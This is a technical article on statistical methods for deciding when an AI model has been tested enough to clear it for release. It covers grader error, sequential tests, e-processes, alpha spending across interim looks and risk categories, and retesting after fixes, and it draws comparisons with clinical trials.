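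Real graders can be worse. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an automated grader caught 69% of the responses that a human annotator judged to be successful attacks, though the researchers deliberately chose a sample with many difficult cases. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), human annotators marked 146 of 5,000 responses as harmful, and the grader missed 76 of them. With a grader that misses this often, about 620 clean trials are needed instead of 299. Most of the misses (63 of 76) were responses that gave the harmful content an educational or explanatory framing. A grader with this weakness could do especially badly on the poison test, where every request is disguised.

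That grader also flagged 233 harmless responses, about 4.8% of all the harmless ones. At that rate, a model that never did any harm would trigger about 14 false alarms in 299 trials and almost never pass. People can check the flagged responses and remove the false alarms, but that won't find the harmful responses the grader missed.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for both errors by moving the pass mark. If a grader flags a share s of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, it will flag a share f + (s − f) × p_u of all answers from a model at the unsafe rate, p_u. Testers estimate s and f from a small set of answers that people have labelled, then lower the pass mark further to allow for uncertainty in those estimates.

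At the error rates from the 5,000 responses, the grader would flag 5.2% of answers from a model with a 1% harm rate and 4.8% from a model with a 0.1% harm rate. Testers would need about 27,000 graded answers to tell these models apart, even if they knew the grader's error rates exactly. If they had to estimate those rates from only the 5,000 human labels, the pass mark would drop to about 4.7%, and a completely harmless model would fail more often than not, however many answers the grader scored. Feng and colleagues found that a grader improves on human labels alone only when it is accurate enough. Their main illustration uses a permitted failure rate of 25%, where false alarms matter far less.

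If testers err on the side of caution and set the grader's false-alarm rate too high, they will dismiss real harm as false alarms and make the model look safer than it is. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine. A newborn girl was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 negative results. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the researchers' own best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%.

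For an unsafe rate of 1%, the simplest method is to have people read all 299 or 473 answers. At 0.01%, they would have to read about 30,000, so testers will need an automated grader. Testers can measure how often the grader misses harmful answers by giving it answers already known to be harmful, provided those are disguised in the ways that real ones would be.

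## Can testers watch the results and stop as soon as they look good?

Testers can't do this with a fixed plan, because the plan's error rate holds only if they chose the number of trials before seeing any results. Suppose a developer sets an unsafe rate of 1% and an alpha of 5%, and plans to run 473 trials and allow one failure. If the testers check after 299 trials and find no failures, they stop and clear the model, since zero failures in 299 trials also passes a 5% test. Otherwise they continue to 473.

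A model at the unsafe rate now has two ways to pass:

- It can get through the first 299 trials without a failure. The probability is 0.99^299, or 4.95%.
- It can fail exactly once in the first 299 trials and not at all in the next 174. The probability is 299 × 0.01 × 0.99^298 × 0.99^174, or 2.60%.

The chance of false clearance is therefore about 7.6%, even though each plan alone keeps it below 5%. The total is less than 10% because many runs that pass one plan by luck would also pass the other. A third chance to pass, at 628 trials with two failures allowed, raises the total to 9.3%. If the testers applied a 5% test after every trial, with no limit on the number of trials, they would eventually clear any model whose harm rate was exactly 1%.

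Stopping as soon as the results look good also leads to false positives in other fields. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies comparing two groups that did not really differ. When the analyst checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first "significant" result, they wrongly found a difference in 37.6% of the studies, although each check had a nominal error rate of 5%.

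Testers can sometimes stop early without changing either error rate. In the 473-trial plan, they can hold the model at the second failure, because no later result could make it pass. Stopping early becomes a problem when it gives the model extra chances to clear, and this is the kind of early stopping that appeals to a developer with a launch date.

Testers who plan to check the results only a few times can divide alpha, the overall false-positive rate they will accept, among those checks. This is called alpha spending. Other methods let testers check after every trial.

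### Wald's test

The best-known of these methods is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* for uses such as factory inspection. After each trial, testers update the likelihood ratio, here the probability of the results so far at the safe rate divided by their probability at the unsafe rate. They clear the model if the ratio rises to an upper boundary A, hold it back if the ratio falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise run another trial.

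If trials are independent, each harmless answer multiplies the ratio by (1 − p_s)/(1 − p_u) and each harmful one multiplies it by p_s/p_u, as in Kaur's calculations. With a safe rate p_s of 0.1% and an unsafe rate p_u of 1%, a harmless answer multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091, and a harmful answer divides it by ten.

The boundaries follow from a short argument. Take all the sequences of results that end in clearance. Each is at least A times as probable at the safe rate as at the unsafe rate, since otherwise the test would not have ended there. Adding them up, the chance of clearing a safe model must be at least A times the chance of clearing an unsafe one. The first chance is 1 − beta and the second is alpha, so:

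1 − beta ≥ A × alpha

The same reasoning for the sequences that end in a hold gives beta ≤ B × (1 − alpha). If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both would be equalities. Wald therefore used these values:

A = (1 − beta)/alpha and B = beta/(1 − alpha)

If both permitted error rates are 5%, A is 19 and B is 1/19. With no failures, the model is cleared once 1.0091^n reaches 19, which takes 326 trials. Each failure adds about 254 to the number of harmless answers needed.

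| Harmful answers so far | Harmless answers needed to clear | Hold if the latest harmful answer came by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | |
| 1 | 580 | never |
| 2 | 835 | trial 185 |
| 3 | 1,089 | trial 440 |

Two failures in the first 185 trials are enough for a hold. A single failure never is, however early it comes, because a ratio of 1/10 is still above the 1/19 threshold.

### What Wald's boundaries guarantee

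In practice the ratio jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, so the error rates differ from the ones the testers asked for. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) states that the true chance of false clearance is still at most alpha/(1 − beta), the true chance of a false hold is at most beta/(1 − alpha), and their sum is at most alpha + beta. In the example, neither error can exceed 5.3%, and together they can't exceed 10%.

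Working through the possible sequences gives a false-clearance rate of about 5.1% and a false-hold rate of about 2.3%. The rates differ because the ratio climbs in steps of less than 1% and barely overshoots the upper boundary, but drops tenfold at each failure and often lands far below the lower one. The false-hold rate is therefore lower than it needs to be. False clearance is the more serious error here, and its rate is slightly too high for a rule that requires "no more than 5%".

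Fischer and Ramdas's simple repair is to use boundaries of 1/alpha and beta. The upper boundary becomes 20, a clean run has to last 332 trials instead of 326, and both limits hold exactly. They also adjust the ratio so that it doesn't overshoot. Their adjusted test never stops later than the repaired one, and in their simulations it needed fewer trials than Wald's original. For harm rates this low, most of the overshoot is on the hold side, so the adjustment can help most there.

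### How many trials Wald's test saves

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with the same or lower error rates than Wald's test needs fewer trials on average, at either the safe or the unsafe rate. The fixed plan of 628 trials with two failures allowed is a fair comparison for the example, because its error rates (5.0% and 2.6%) are close to those of Wald's test. The averages below are rounded to the nearest five and assume that testers using the fixed plan stop at the third failure.

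| True harm rate | Fixed plan, average trials | Wald's test, average trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 625 | 415 |
| 0.39% | 530 | 530 |
| 1% | 295 | 245 |

Wald's test takes a third fewer trials than the fixed plan for a model at the safe rate. It takes about a sixth fewer for a model at the unsafe rate, because the fixed plan also stops early when failures accumulate.

Wald's test is weakest in the middle row, where the harm rate is about 0.39%, or 1 in 255. At that rate, the occasional failures cancel out the gains from harmless answers, and the ratio drifts up and down without heading for either boundary. The test then saves no trials on average. It also has no maximum length, and about 12% of campaigns would still be undecided after 1,000 trials. The longest campaigns are therefore spent on models for which a developer would accept either verdict. Finding a test that keeps this worst case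 short is called the Kiefer–Weiss problem, and the references in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* include work on it from 1962 to 1982.

A simple remedy is to set a maximum number of trials in advance and hold any model still undecided at that point. This can only reduce false clearances. In the example, a cap of 1,000 trials lowers them from 5.1% to 5.0% and raises false holds from 2.3% to 4.4%, still within the 5% limit. But the guarantee no longer applies if the developer clears undecided models because time has run out.

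### Betting against the claim that a model is unsafe

Wald's test has two boundaries fixed in advance, but testers may want more freedom, for instance to stop when the budget runs out and resume if more money arrives. An e-process gives them that freedom. It is a running measure of evidence whose error guarantee holds whenever testing stops. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it as a gambler's fortune.

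A tester could start with $1 and bet against the claim that the model's harm rate is 1% or more. The odds would be fair at a rate of exactly 1%, so every 99 cents staked on a harmless answer would win 1 cent if the bet succeeds and be lost if it fails. If the claim is true, the bets are fair at best, and no betting strategy can be expected to make money. Turning $1 into a large sum is therefore evidence that the claim is false.

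If the tester stakes 90% of the current fortune on every trial, a harmless answer multiplies the fortune by 1 + 0.9/99, or 1.0091, and a harmful answer cuts it to a tenth. Wald's test uses the same factors, so its likelihood ratio is the fortune of a tester who always stakes 90%.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, gives a stopping rule based on the fortune. If the bets are fair or worse, the probability that a fortune starting at $1 ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha. To see why, suppose the tester stops on reaching $20. The expected fortune at that point can't be more than the starting $1, so the chance of reaching $20 can't be more than 1 in 20. The tester can therefore look after every trial and clear the model the first time the fortune reaches $20, and the chance of false clearance stays at or below 5% however long testing continues.

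The stake determines how quickly a good model passes and how well it survives a failure.

| Share of fortune staked | Clean trials needed | Further clean trials per failure | Average trials to clear a model at 0.1% | Average trials to clear a model at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | can't recover | may never clear it | may never clear it |
| 90% | 332 | 254 | 445 | may never clear it |
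| 50% | 595 | 138 | 690 | 1,940 |

The first row is the fixed test, which requires 299 trials without a failure. In betting terms, the tester stakes everything on each answer and loses it all at the first harmful one. The 90% stake suits a model that fails 0.1% of the time but is too high for one that fails 0.5% of the time, where the losses outweigh the gains in the long run. The tester may change the stake from trial to trial, as long as it is set before the result is seen. Choosing between the first two rows after seeing whether a failure occurred would bring back the two-chance problem.

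The tester can validly get two chances by putting 50 cents on each of the first two strategies and adding up the two fortunes. A clean run then clears the model after 313 trials instead of 299. If a failure occurs, the first 50 cents is gone, but the second can still grow to $20 after 663 harmless answers in all. The 5% limit covers both routes to clearance together.

### The price of stopping at any time

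The e-process with a 90% stake takes slightly more trials than Wald's test. A clean run takes 332 trials instead of 326, and a model at the safe rate takes about 445 on average instead of 415. But this e-process has no lower boundary, so it can never end in a decision against a model. Testers would have to add a rule for holding a model back, or stop when the money ran out.

With a fixed budget of 628 trials, the fixed plan clears a model at the safe rate 97% of the time and the e-process only 90%, but the e-process clears 72% of models at the safe rate after just 332 trials. It also clears about 4.5% of models at the unsafe rate, less than the permitted 5%, because it reserves some of its alpha for trials that may never take place. In Patra and Jha's simulation the reserve was larger, and their e-process produced false positives in 2.2% of studies against a limit of 5%.

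Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that this approach is formally equivalent to clinical trials whose later stages depend on earlier results. They also show that designers of clinical trials usually try to use up the whole permitted error, whereas e-processes leave some unused so that testing can continue. If the fortune stands at $12 when the budget runs out, the testers can report that figure and a later team can continue from it.

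A fortune of $12 would also have been enough for an alpha of 10%. Brannath and Fischer describe a guarantee that holds even if testers choose alpha after seeing the data, but it limits an average loss instead of the probability of error. For a release decision, it seems wiser to fix alpha first, since the developer would otherwise have a reason to pick whichever value lets the model pass.

Testers can also use bets to estimate a harm rate. They run a separate bet against every candidate rate and discard a candidate when the fortune from betting against it reaches 1/alpha. The candidates that remain after each trial form a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals. With probability at least 1 − alpha, every interval in the series contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance. With 90% stakes, the upper limit after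 n clean trials is about 3.3/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three. After 299 clean trials, being able to stop at any time therefore raises the limit only slightly, from 1.0% to 1.1%.

This method doesn't work if the trials are too alike. The bets are fair only if, for an unsafe model, every trial has at least a 1% chance of harm given all the results so far. With families of similar prompts, a few harmless answers make the next one likely to be harmless too, so the fortune can grow even if the model is unsafe. Drawing every prompt independently and at random from the whole collection avoids this, though the result then applies only to that collection.

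### Estimating and ranking language models

Most published uses of sequential methods on language models measure how well a model performs, which is a different question from whether to release it.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used records of 206 models that process both images and text, tested on 31 benchmarks. Their method checks the results after each batch of 100 questions and widens the margin of error to allow for the repeated checks. Stopping once the margin was 2.5 percentage points either way saved 80% of the computation. Stopping instead when more questions would barely narrow the margin saved 44% and lost only 0.132 points of precision.

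Their framework includes a rule much closer to a clearance decision, which stops when a score is confidently above or below a threshold. But the 80% saving comes from the precision rule, and a margin of 2.5 points is too wide to show whether a harm rate is below 1%. The method also relies on a normal approximation, which is least accurate for scores near zero. Arviv and colleagues write that users can stop for any reason without losing the guarantees, but this holds only within the number of looks planned at the start.

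Careless peeking can make AI evaluation results unreliable too. *CELEUS* (2026) tested an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which sorts questions into groups as results come in and stops when its interval is narrow enough. In a simulation built to expose the problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true score 16.1% of the time, rather than the intended 5% or less. *CELEUS* proposes an alternative based on e-processes, which missed it 2.1% of the time.

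*CELEUS* starts from a large pool of questions. A small model helps predict which answers the target model will get wrong, and the method checks more answers where those predictions look doubtful. It corrects for the uneven selection, so the estimate isn't biased towards the difficult questions. On three benchmarks, it needed 54% to 62% fewer checked answers than a standard e-process to reach an interval 5 points wide. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it needed 3,242 answers instead of 8,144.

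A version that dropped the small model and picked questions at random still needed 37% to 46% fewer checked answers than the standard method, so much of the saving did not come from how questions were selected. The figures count only checked answers, and the target model still has to answer every question in the pool. The method is therefore more worthwhile when people do the checking than when running the model is the main expense.

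Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, are more doubtful about choosing questions cleverly. They used older models' results on the same questions to predict where a new model would struggle, and built confidence sequences for its average score that stay valid even if the predictions are poor. But in their experiments, picking questions at random sometimes narrowed the interval faster than the more elaborate rules. One reason is that when a question with a tiny chance of selection is picked, its result gets a huge weight, so the bets used to build the confidence sequence must stay small to be safe. *CELEUS* limits this problem by giving every remaining question at least 40% of the chance it would have under random selection.

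The optstop package described in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also stops when an estimate is precise enough, using Bayesian statistics.

These tools would need a lot of adapting before they could clear a model on a rare harm. *CELEUS*, for example, adds an allowance because its pool is only a sample of all possible questions. For its smallest pool, with 68,221 questions, the allowance is 0.57 percentage points either way, no matter how many answers people check. That matters little for a score of 80%, but it is more than half of an unsafe rate of 1%, even before testers allow for any other uncertainty.

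### Tests that can lead to a verdict

Bhardwaj (2026) used Wald's test in *AgentAssay* to check whether a change to an AI agent had made it worse. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 per scenario to detect a ten-percentage-point drop in the success rate. At $5 to $15 a run, checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj expected Wald's test to halve the number of runs, and in experiments with five models and three scenarios it cut the number by 78%.

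That test, by contrast, assumes that the agent is no worse until the results show otherwise. It limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% and the chance of missing a real decline to 10%. A developer who used it for clearance would therefore accept a 10% chance of wrongly clearing an agent whose performance had dropped by much more than most harm rates worth worrying about. Bhardwaj does allow a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there have been too few runs to decide.

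*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presumes that acting is unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. Its system samples five answers to each question, takes the most common one and uses the share that agree as a measure of confidence. For each of 15 possible confidence thresholds, an e-process accumulates evidence against the hypothesis that acting on answers above that threshold is unsafe. The method decides when a model already in use may act, but the same logic applies to clearing a model for release.

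*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) also covers models in use. For a single question, the system samples answers until it can show that the rate of false ones is acceptable or unacceptable, or until it runs out of samples. As with Wald's test, sampling takes longer when the rate is close to the limit.

Two bounds can both stay valid whenever testing stops yet need very different numbers of samples. Mohandas uses a general-purpose confidence sequence that works for any score between 0 and 1 but doesn't exploit how little results vary when failures are rare. By its formula, 299 clean samples give an upper limit of 9.9% on the failure rate, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 32,000. The betting method with a 90% stake reaches 1% with 332.

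*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) shows that e-processes can also remain valid when auditors choose tests based on earlier results.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential test for the absence of a dangerous capability is the closest match to a release decision. It is a version of Wald's test, and their saving of up to 40% applies when the capability is absent. A developer's saving depends on the fixed plan it would otherwise have used. In the poison example, a model that never fails passes Wald's test after 326 trials. That is 48% fewer than the 628-trial plan, but 9% more than the plan that requires 299 clean trials and holds the model back at the first failure.

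## How is the permitted error divided among interim looks and risk categories?

A program can check the evidence after every request it sends to a model. Expert red teamers work in longer stretches, so their results may come in only a few times during a campaign. Clinical researchers, whose patients enrol over months or years, have a similar problem. They use group sequential tests, which allow a study to end at one of a few interim looks (analyses made before all the planned data are in). To keep the overall error within its limit, every look must require stronger evidence than a single test would.

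### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

Clinical statisticians usually measure the evidence with a z-score, the number of standard errors by which a result exceeds the result expected from a useless treatment. A single one-sided test at 5% requires a z-score of 1.645. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2021) lists the boundaries that keep the overall error at 5% over five equally spaced looks. Pocock's method (1977) sets a boundary of 2.12 at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's method (1979) starts at 3.92 and falls to 2.77, 2.26, 1.96 and 1.75. Their boundary at look j of K is a constant multiplied by √(K/j).

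Pocock's boundaries make it easier to stop early than O'Brien-Fleming's, but the study has to be larger if it runs to the end. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols*, part of an online textbook, compares the two for a study with three looks, an alpha of 2.5% and a 90% chance of detecting a treatment that works. Compared with a study without interim looks, the maximum size is 15% larger under Pocock and 1.6% larger under O'Brien-Fleming. If the treatment works as well as expected, the average size is 28% smaller under Pocock and 20% smaller under O'Brien-Fleming.

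### Spending alpha over a campaign

Both methods assume a known number of equally spaced looks. Lan and DeMets relaxed this assumption in 1983 with the alpha-spending function, a curve showing how much of alpha testers may use by each point in testing. In a release decision, testers fix a maximum number of trials and a curve that rises from zero to alpha. At each look, they set the boundary so that the chance of having cleared an unsafe model by then does not exceed the curve.

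Zhou and Ji give two common curves, where t is the share of the maximum number of trials completed:

Pocock type: alpha × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien-Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(q/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and q is the value it exceeds with probability alpha/2. For an alpha of 5%, q is 1.96. With four equally spaced looks, the curves allow these cumulative chances of false clearance:

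| Share of trials completed | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.009% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.56% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

If a look scheduled for halfway happens at 60%, testers read the allowance for 60% off the curve. They may change the number and timing of looks, but not in response to the results. A tester who adds a look because the last batch went well is again stopping when the results look good. The maximum also has to stay fixed, because the curve measures progress against it, and a campaign that has used its whole 5% has no permitted error left for an extension.

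Neither curve is optimal in any formal sense. In *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026) searched directly for the boundaries that minimise the average sample size when the treatment works. The best boundaries usually spent much of alpha early. They needed 5–10% fewer observations than Pocock's or Lan and DeMets's boundaries and 25–35% fewer than O'Brien and Fleming's.

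Medical regulators have reasons to be slower to allow early stopping. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline published by the American drug regulator, the FDA, says that stopping early for success typically requires highly persuasive results. A short study also reveals less about side effects and particular groups of patients, so the draft says a study should reach a minimum size before any early stop. Clearing a chat model early on the poison test would similarly leave fewer answers in each language or style of disguise. A developer gains almost nothing by accepting this loss of detail when trials are automated and cost little, but Ham and colleagues' savings matter more when each trial takes an expert a day.

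### Why rare failures leave little room for early clearance

In the poison test, with an unsafe rate of 1%, the shortest plan clears a model after 299 harmless answers and allows no failures. This plan can't have a useful interim look. A model at the unsafe rate has a 22% chance of getting through 150 trials without a failure, and still just over a 5% chance of getting through 298. Clearing a model before trial 299 would therefore break the 5% limit, however testers divided alpha. Clearing it at trial 299 uses 4.95% of the 5% allowed, which leaves almost nothing for another route to clearance.

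The same limit applies at every look, so testers can calculate how many clean trials a look requires by putting the error the curve allows by then into the earlier formula for a clean run. At the first of four equal looks, the Pocock-type curve allows 1.8%, which requires 401 clean trials and makes the maximum for the whole campaign about 1,600. The O'Brien-Fleming type allows 0.009%, which requires 929 clean trials and a maximum of about 3,700. A fixed plan that permits one failure needs only 473 trials.

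Testers can do better by scheduling looks for points where a verdict is possible. Suppose they clear the model at an interim look if it has had no failures, and otherwise continue to a final look, where they clear it if it has had only one. They hold the model at the second failure. All the plans below keep false clearance under 5%, and each passes about 91% or 92% of models with a harm rate of 0.1%. The averages are for such a model and are rounded to the nearest ten.

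| Alpha allowed at the interim look | Trials at interim look | Maximum trials | Average trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interim look | none | 473 | 460 |
| 1% | 459 | 473 | 450 |
| 2.5% | 368 | 497 | 390 |
| 4% | 321 | 573 | 370 |

Saving most of alpha for the final look, similar to O'Brien and Fleming's approach, doesn't increase the maximum number of trials here, but it barely reduces the average. Splitting alpha equally looks like the best trade-off, since it adds 24 trials to the maximum and lowers the average by about 70. Using 4% early lowers the average by another 20 but adds 76 to the maximum.

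These figures come from exact binomial probabilities. The z-scores used in medicine rely on a normal approximation, which works poorly when an unsafe model fails only about three times in 299 trials. If testers calculate the standard error from the 1% unsafe rate, a run with no failures reaches the usual 5% threshold of 1.645 after 268 trials, but an unsafe model has a 6.8% chance of completing that many without failing. At stricter thresholds, the approximation requires too many trials. For a 1% error limit, it gives 536 clean trials, although 459 are enough.

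The problem is worse if testers estimate the standard error from the results, because the z-score is then infinite after a single harmless answer.

A similar fault probably explains an odd result in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026), which simulated a drug study with a look after every pair of patients. The group sequential test detected a working drug only 10% of the time, and its error rate was 4.3% although they had calibrated it to 2.5%. The 10% and 4.3% are close to the chance that the first two treated patients respond and the first two untreated ones don't, which is 9.9% if the drug works and 4.4% if it doesn't. When that happens, the estimated standard error is zero, so the result would cross the boundary however high it was. The paper instead attributes the loss of power to the strict boundaries that so many looks require.

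### Planned looks or freedom to stop at any time

Sokolova and Sokolov's other simulations compare planned looks and e-processes more fairly. In one, a drug raised the response rate from 30% to 45%, with up to 200 patients in each group and an alpha of 2.5%. With five looks, the group sequential test detected the benefit 87% of the time and the e-process 69%. With 20 looks, the figures were 86% and 72%, and both methods used about 140 patients per group on average. The e-process falsely declared success in 1.2% of studies, leaving about half the permitted error unused. Across 18 combinations of response rate, benefit and number of looks, the e-process's detection rate was about 2 to 29 percentage points lower than the group sequential test's, and the gap was largest when the benefit was small.

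The poison test shows a gap of similar size. With at most 497 trials, the equal-split plan clears 92% of models with the safe failure rate of 0.1%. The e-process with a 90% stake clears 72%, because a single failure postpones clearance until at least trial 587, beyond the limit.

In return, testers using an e-process can still add looks or extend the campaign. Ham and colleagues recommend such methods when data are plentiful and monitoring may go on indefinitely, and group sequential tests when a budget fixes the maximum sample size. By that reasoning, e-processes suit automated requests, and planned looks suit a fixed number of expert sessions.

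Sokolova and Sokolov also suggest running both, using the group sequential test for the decision and the e-process as supplementary evidence. The developer has to set these roles in advance. If either method could clear a model for release, the model would have two chances to pass, and the two methods' error limits would have to add up to no more than alpha.

### Stopping for harm or futility

Clinical trials can also stop because a treatment seems harmful, or for futility, meaning that it has little chance of succeeding by the end. In release testing, either would mean holding the model back before the campaign is complete. Such stops reduce false positives but also power, as Zhou and Ji point out for futility. Testers can therefore set these boundaries without using any of alpha, but they will get more false holds.

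Clinical trials usually require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), also a draft, calls this appropriate in most cases. The difference can be large. In the protocol for a study of hydroxychloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, a z-score of 2.37 in the direction of harm crosses the boundary a quarter of the way through. Chance alone would produce a result that extreme in about one in 110 studies. Crossing the boundary for benefit at the same point takes a z-score of 4.33, which chance alone would produce in about one in 130,000. The planners used a Pocock-type curve for harm because they weren't trying to prove harm definitively.

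An AI developer could hold back a model after one reproduced answer that would help someone build a weapon, even under a plan that tolerates a few minor failures. The developer would need to define serious and minor harm separately before testing starts.

Futility rules often use conditional power, the chance of eventual success given the results so far. *Efficacy of a needle-free blood collection device (PIVO Pro)* plans one look after two-thirds of its patients and will consider stopping if conditional power is below 20%. Suppose testers on the 473-trial poison plan see a failure at trial 50. The model can now pass only if its remaining 423 answers are all harmless. The chance of that is 65% if its harm rate is 0.1% but 12% if the rate is 0.5%, so testers have to specify in the rule which rate to assume. They can also derive futility boundaries from a spending function for beta, as *Adaptive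 designs in critical care trials* describes.

The boundary's shape can determine whether a study stops early. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using both types of spending function. With O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, the trial needed 702 patients and would have continued past its second look. With Pocock boundaries, it needed 838 and would have stopped there for futility. The estimated benefit was nearly the same in both analyses.

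The draft E20 guideline recommends treating futility rules as non-binding. Stopping for futility prevents some false positives, so a planner could relax the clearance boundary and stay within the permitted error, but only if everyone obeyed the futility rule. A developer under pressure to launch might well keep testing a model after the futility rule was met, so it is safer to set the clearance boundary as if there were no such rule.

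### Who sees the interim results?

In medicine, an independent data monitoring committee often applies these boundaries. A University of Washington course, *SISCER Mod13 Day2*, describes a typical committee as three to nine outside experts who meet once or twice a year. Under the FDA draft, a written charter should set out the meeting schedule, the planned analyses and the recommendations the committee may make. Members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the company running the study or its direct competitors, apart from payment for their committee work. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the study, and the company decides. American rules require a committee only for some emergency research done without patients' consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one when patients risk death or serious illness.

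The company should not normally see interim results broken down by treatment, because knowing them could change how it runs the study. Similarly, an AI developer that saw which poison requests had succeeded could train the model to refuse those requests, and the remaining trials would then test a different model. But the developer also needs to know about dangerous failures so that it can fix them. A committee could keep the requests confidential until the verdict, unless the results crossed the harm boundary first.

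DeMets and Lan (1994) warned that statistical boundaries are not absolute decision rules, since committees have to weigh other factors. In release testing, a committee can hold a model that has met the clearance boundary without increasing the risk of false clearance, for example because red teamers found something the trials didn't cover. But if the committee may also clear a model that has missed the boundary, alpha no longer limits that risk.

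### Testing many risk categories

Developers test for several dangers at once. Whether they must also divide alpha among them depends on what they want to conclude.

Suppose a developer tests ten risk categories, allows at most a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model in each, and releases a model only if it passes all ten tests. A model that is unsafe in hacking has at most a 5% chance of passing the hacking test, and the other nine tests can't raise its chance of release. The same argument holds for a model unsafe in several categories. The developer can therefore use the full 5% in every category, without correcting for the number of categories, and divide it among that category's interim looks.

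Requiring a model to pass in every category raises the chance of a false hold. On the 473-trial plan, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% in every category passes each test 92% of the time, but it passes all ten only about 43% of the time if the results are independent. Running 773 trials per category and allowing three failures in each raises the chance of passing all ten to about 92%.

A developer might instead publish a list of the categories in which the model passed. If the model is at the unsafe rate in all ten, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one test by luck, which would put a false claim on the list. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance to alpha by dividing alpha by the number of categories. At 0.5% each, the model has to complete 528 trials without a failure instead of 299. With 100 categories it has to complete 757, because the requirement grows only with the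 logarithm of the number of categories. *ProxyGuard* (2026) derives the same kind of minimum for tests of randomised methods of releasing data.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide both Bonferroni and Simes corrections for claims that a model lacks several dangerous capabilities. Simes's method calculates a p-value for each of m risk categories, which is the chance that a model at the unsafe rate would do at least as well as the tested model did. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the i-th smallest is at most i × alpha/m for any i, where alpha is the permitted error. If so, testers can reject the possibility that the model is unsafe in every category, but this result alone doesn't show which categories are safe.

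Hochberg's procedure, which builds on Simes's, can identify which categories pass. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most alpha/(m − i + 1), and passes that category and all those with smaller p-values. If all ten categories have 299 clean trials, each p-value is just under 5% and all ten pass. If the model fails badly in hacking, the other nine can still pass with 368 clean trials each, compared with 528 under Bonferroni. Unlike Bonferroni, Hochberg's procedure requires the results to be independent or related in certain ways. Separately drawn requests for each category give independent results for a given model, but scoring the same conversations for several harms may not.

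A correction can also be stricter than the claim requires. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) looks for new types of failure in about 700,000 simulated uses. If no new type turns up at least ten times, the method rules out types more frequent than 0.00286%, at an overall error of 5%. A type at that rate would appear 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This matches a Bonferroni split of the 5% among ten new types, the most that the method assumes. But if the claim is only that no type exceeds the limit, the argument for passing every category applies here too, so the error need not be split. The same data would then support a limit of about 0.00224%. Both limits assume that the search recognises every type that appears at least ten times.

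The exemption from correction also depends on keeping the list of categories fixed and testing the model once. Dropping a category after a failure removes the test that protected against that danger, and retraining the model and testing it again gives it another chance to pass. Because of such repeated chances, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides alpha among successive updates, which makes later updates harder to approve.

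## What happens to the evidence when a model is fixed, retrained or replaced?

When testers find a harmful answer, the developer usually changes the model and testing resumes. The changed model's harm rate may be lower than the old model's, the same or higher. The earlier trials measured the old model, so they count towards clearing the new one only if testers assume something about what the change did. Discarding the earlier results and starting again is often not the cautious choice, although it looks like it.

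### Starting the count again

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studies software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator had offered to show, using a simulator, that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (situations in which the reactor must shut down). If testers start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 simulated demands without a failure make them 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The classical calculation requires 4,603.

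If the software fails during the test, engineers have to repair the fault, regardless of the statistics. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and require it to handle another 4,602 demands without failure. This ignores the successes before the failure, but it also ignores the failure itself. Even if the repairs achieve nothing, the software will eventually pass if engineers keep repeating the test.

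This can happen quickly in the poison test. A model at the 1% unsafe rate has about a 5% chance of completing 299 clean trials. Its chance of passing at least once is 22% over five attempts and 40% over ten. Most attempts end early, so ten attempts take fewer than 1,000 trials in total on average.

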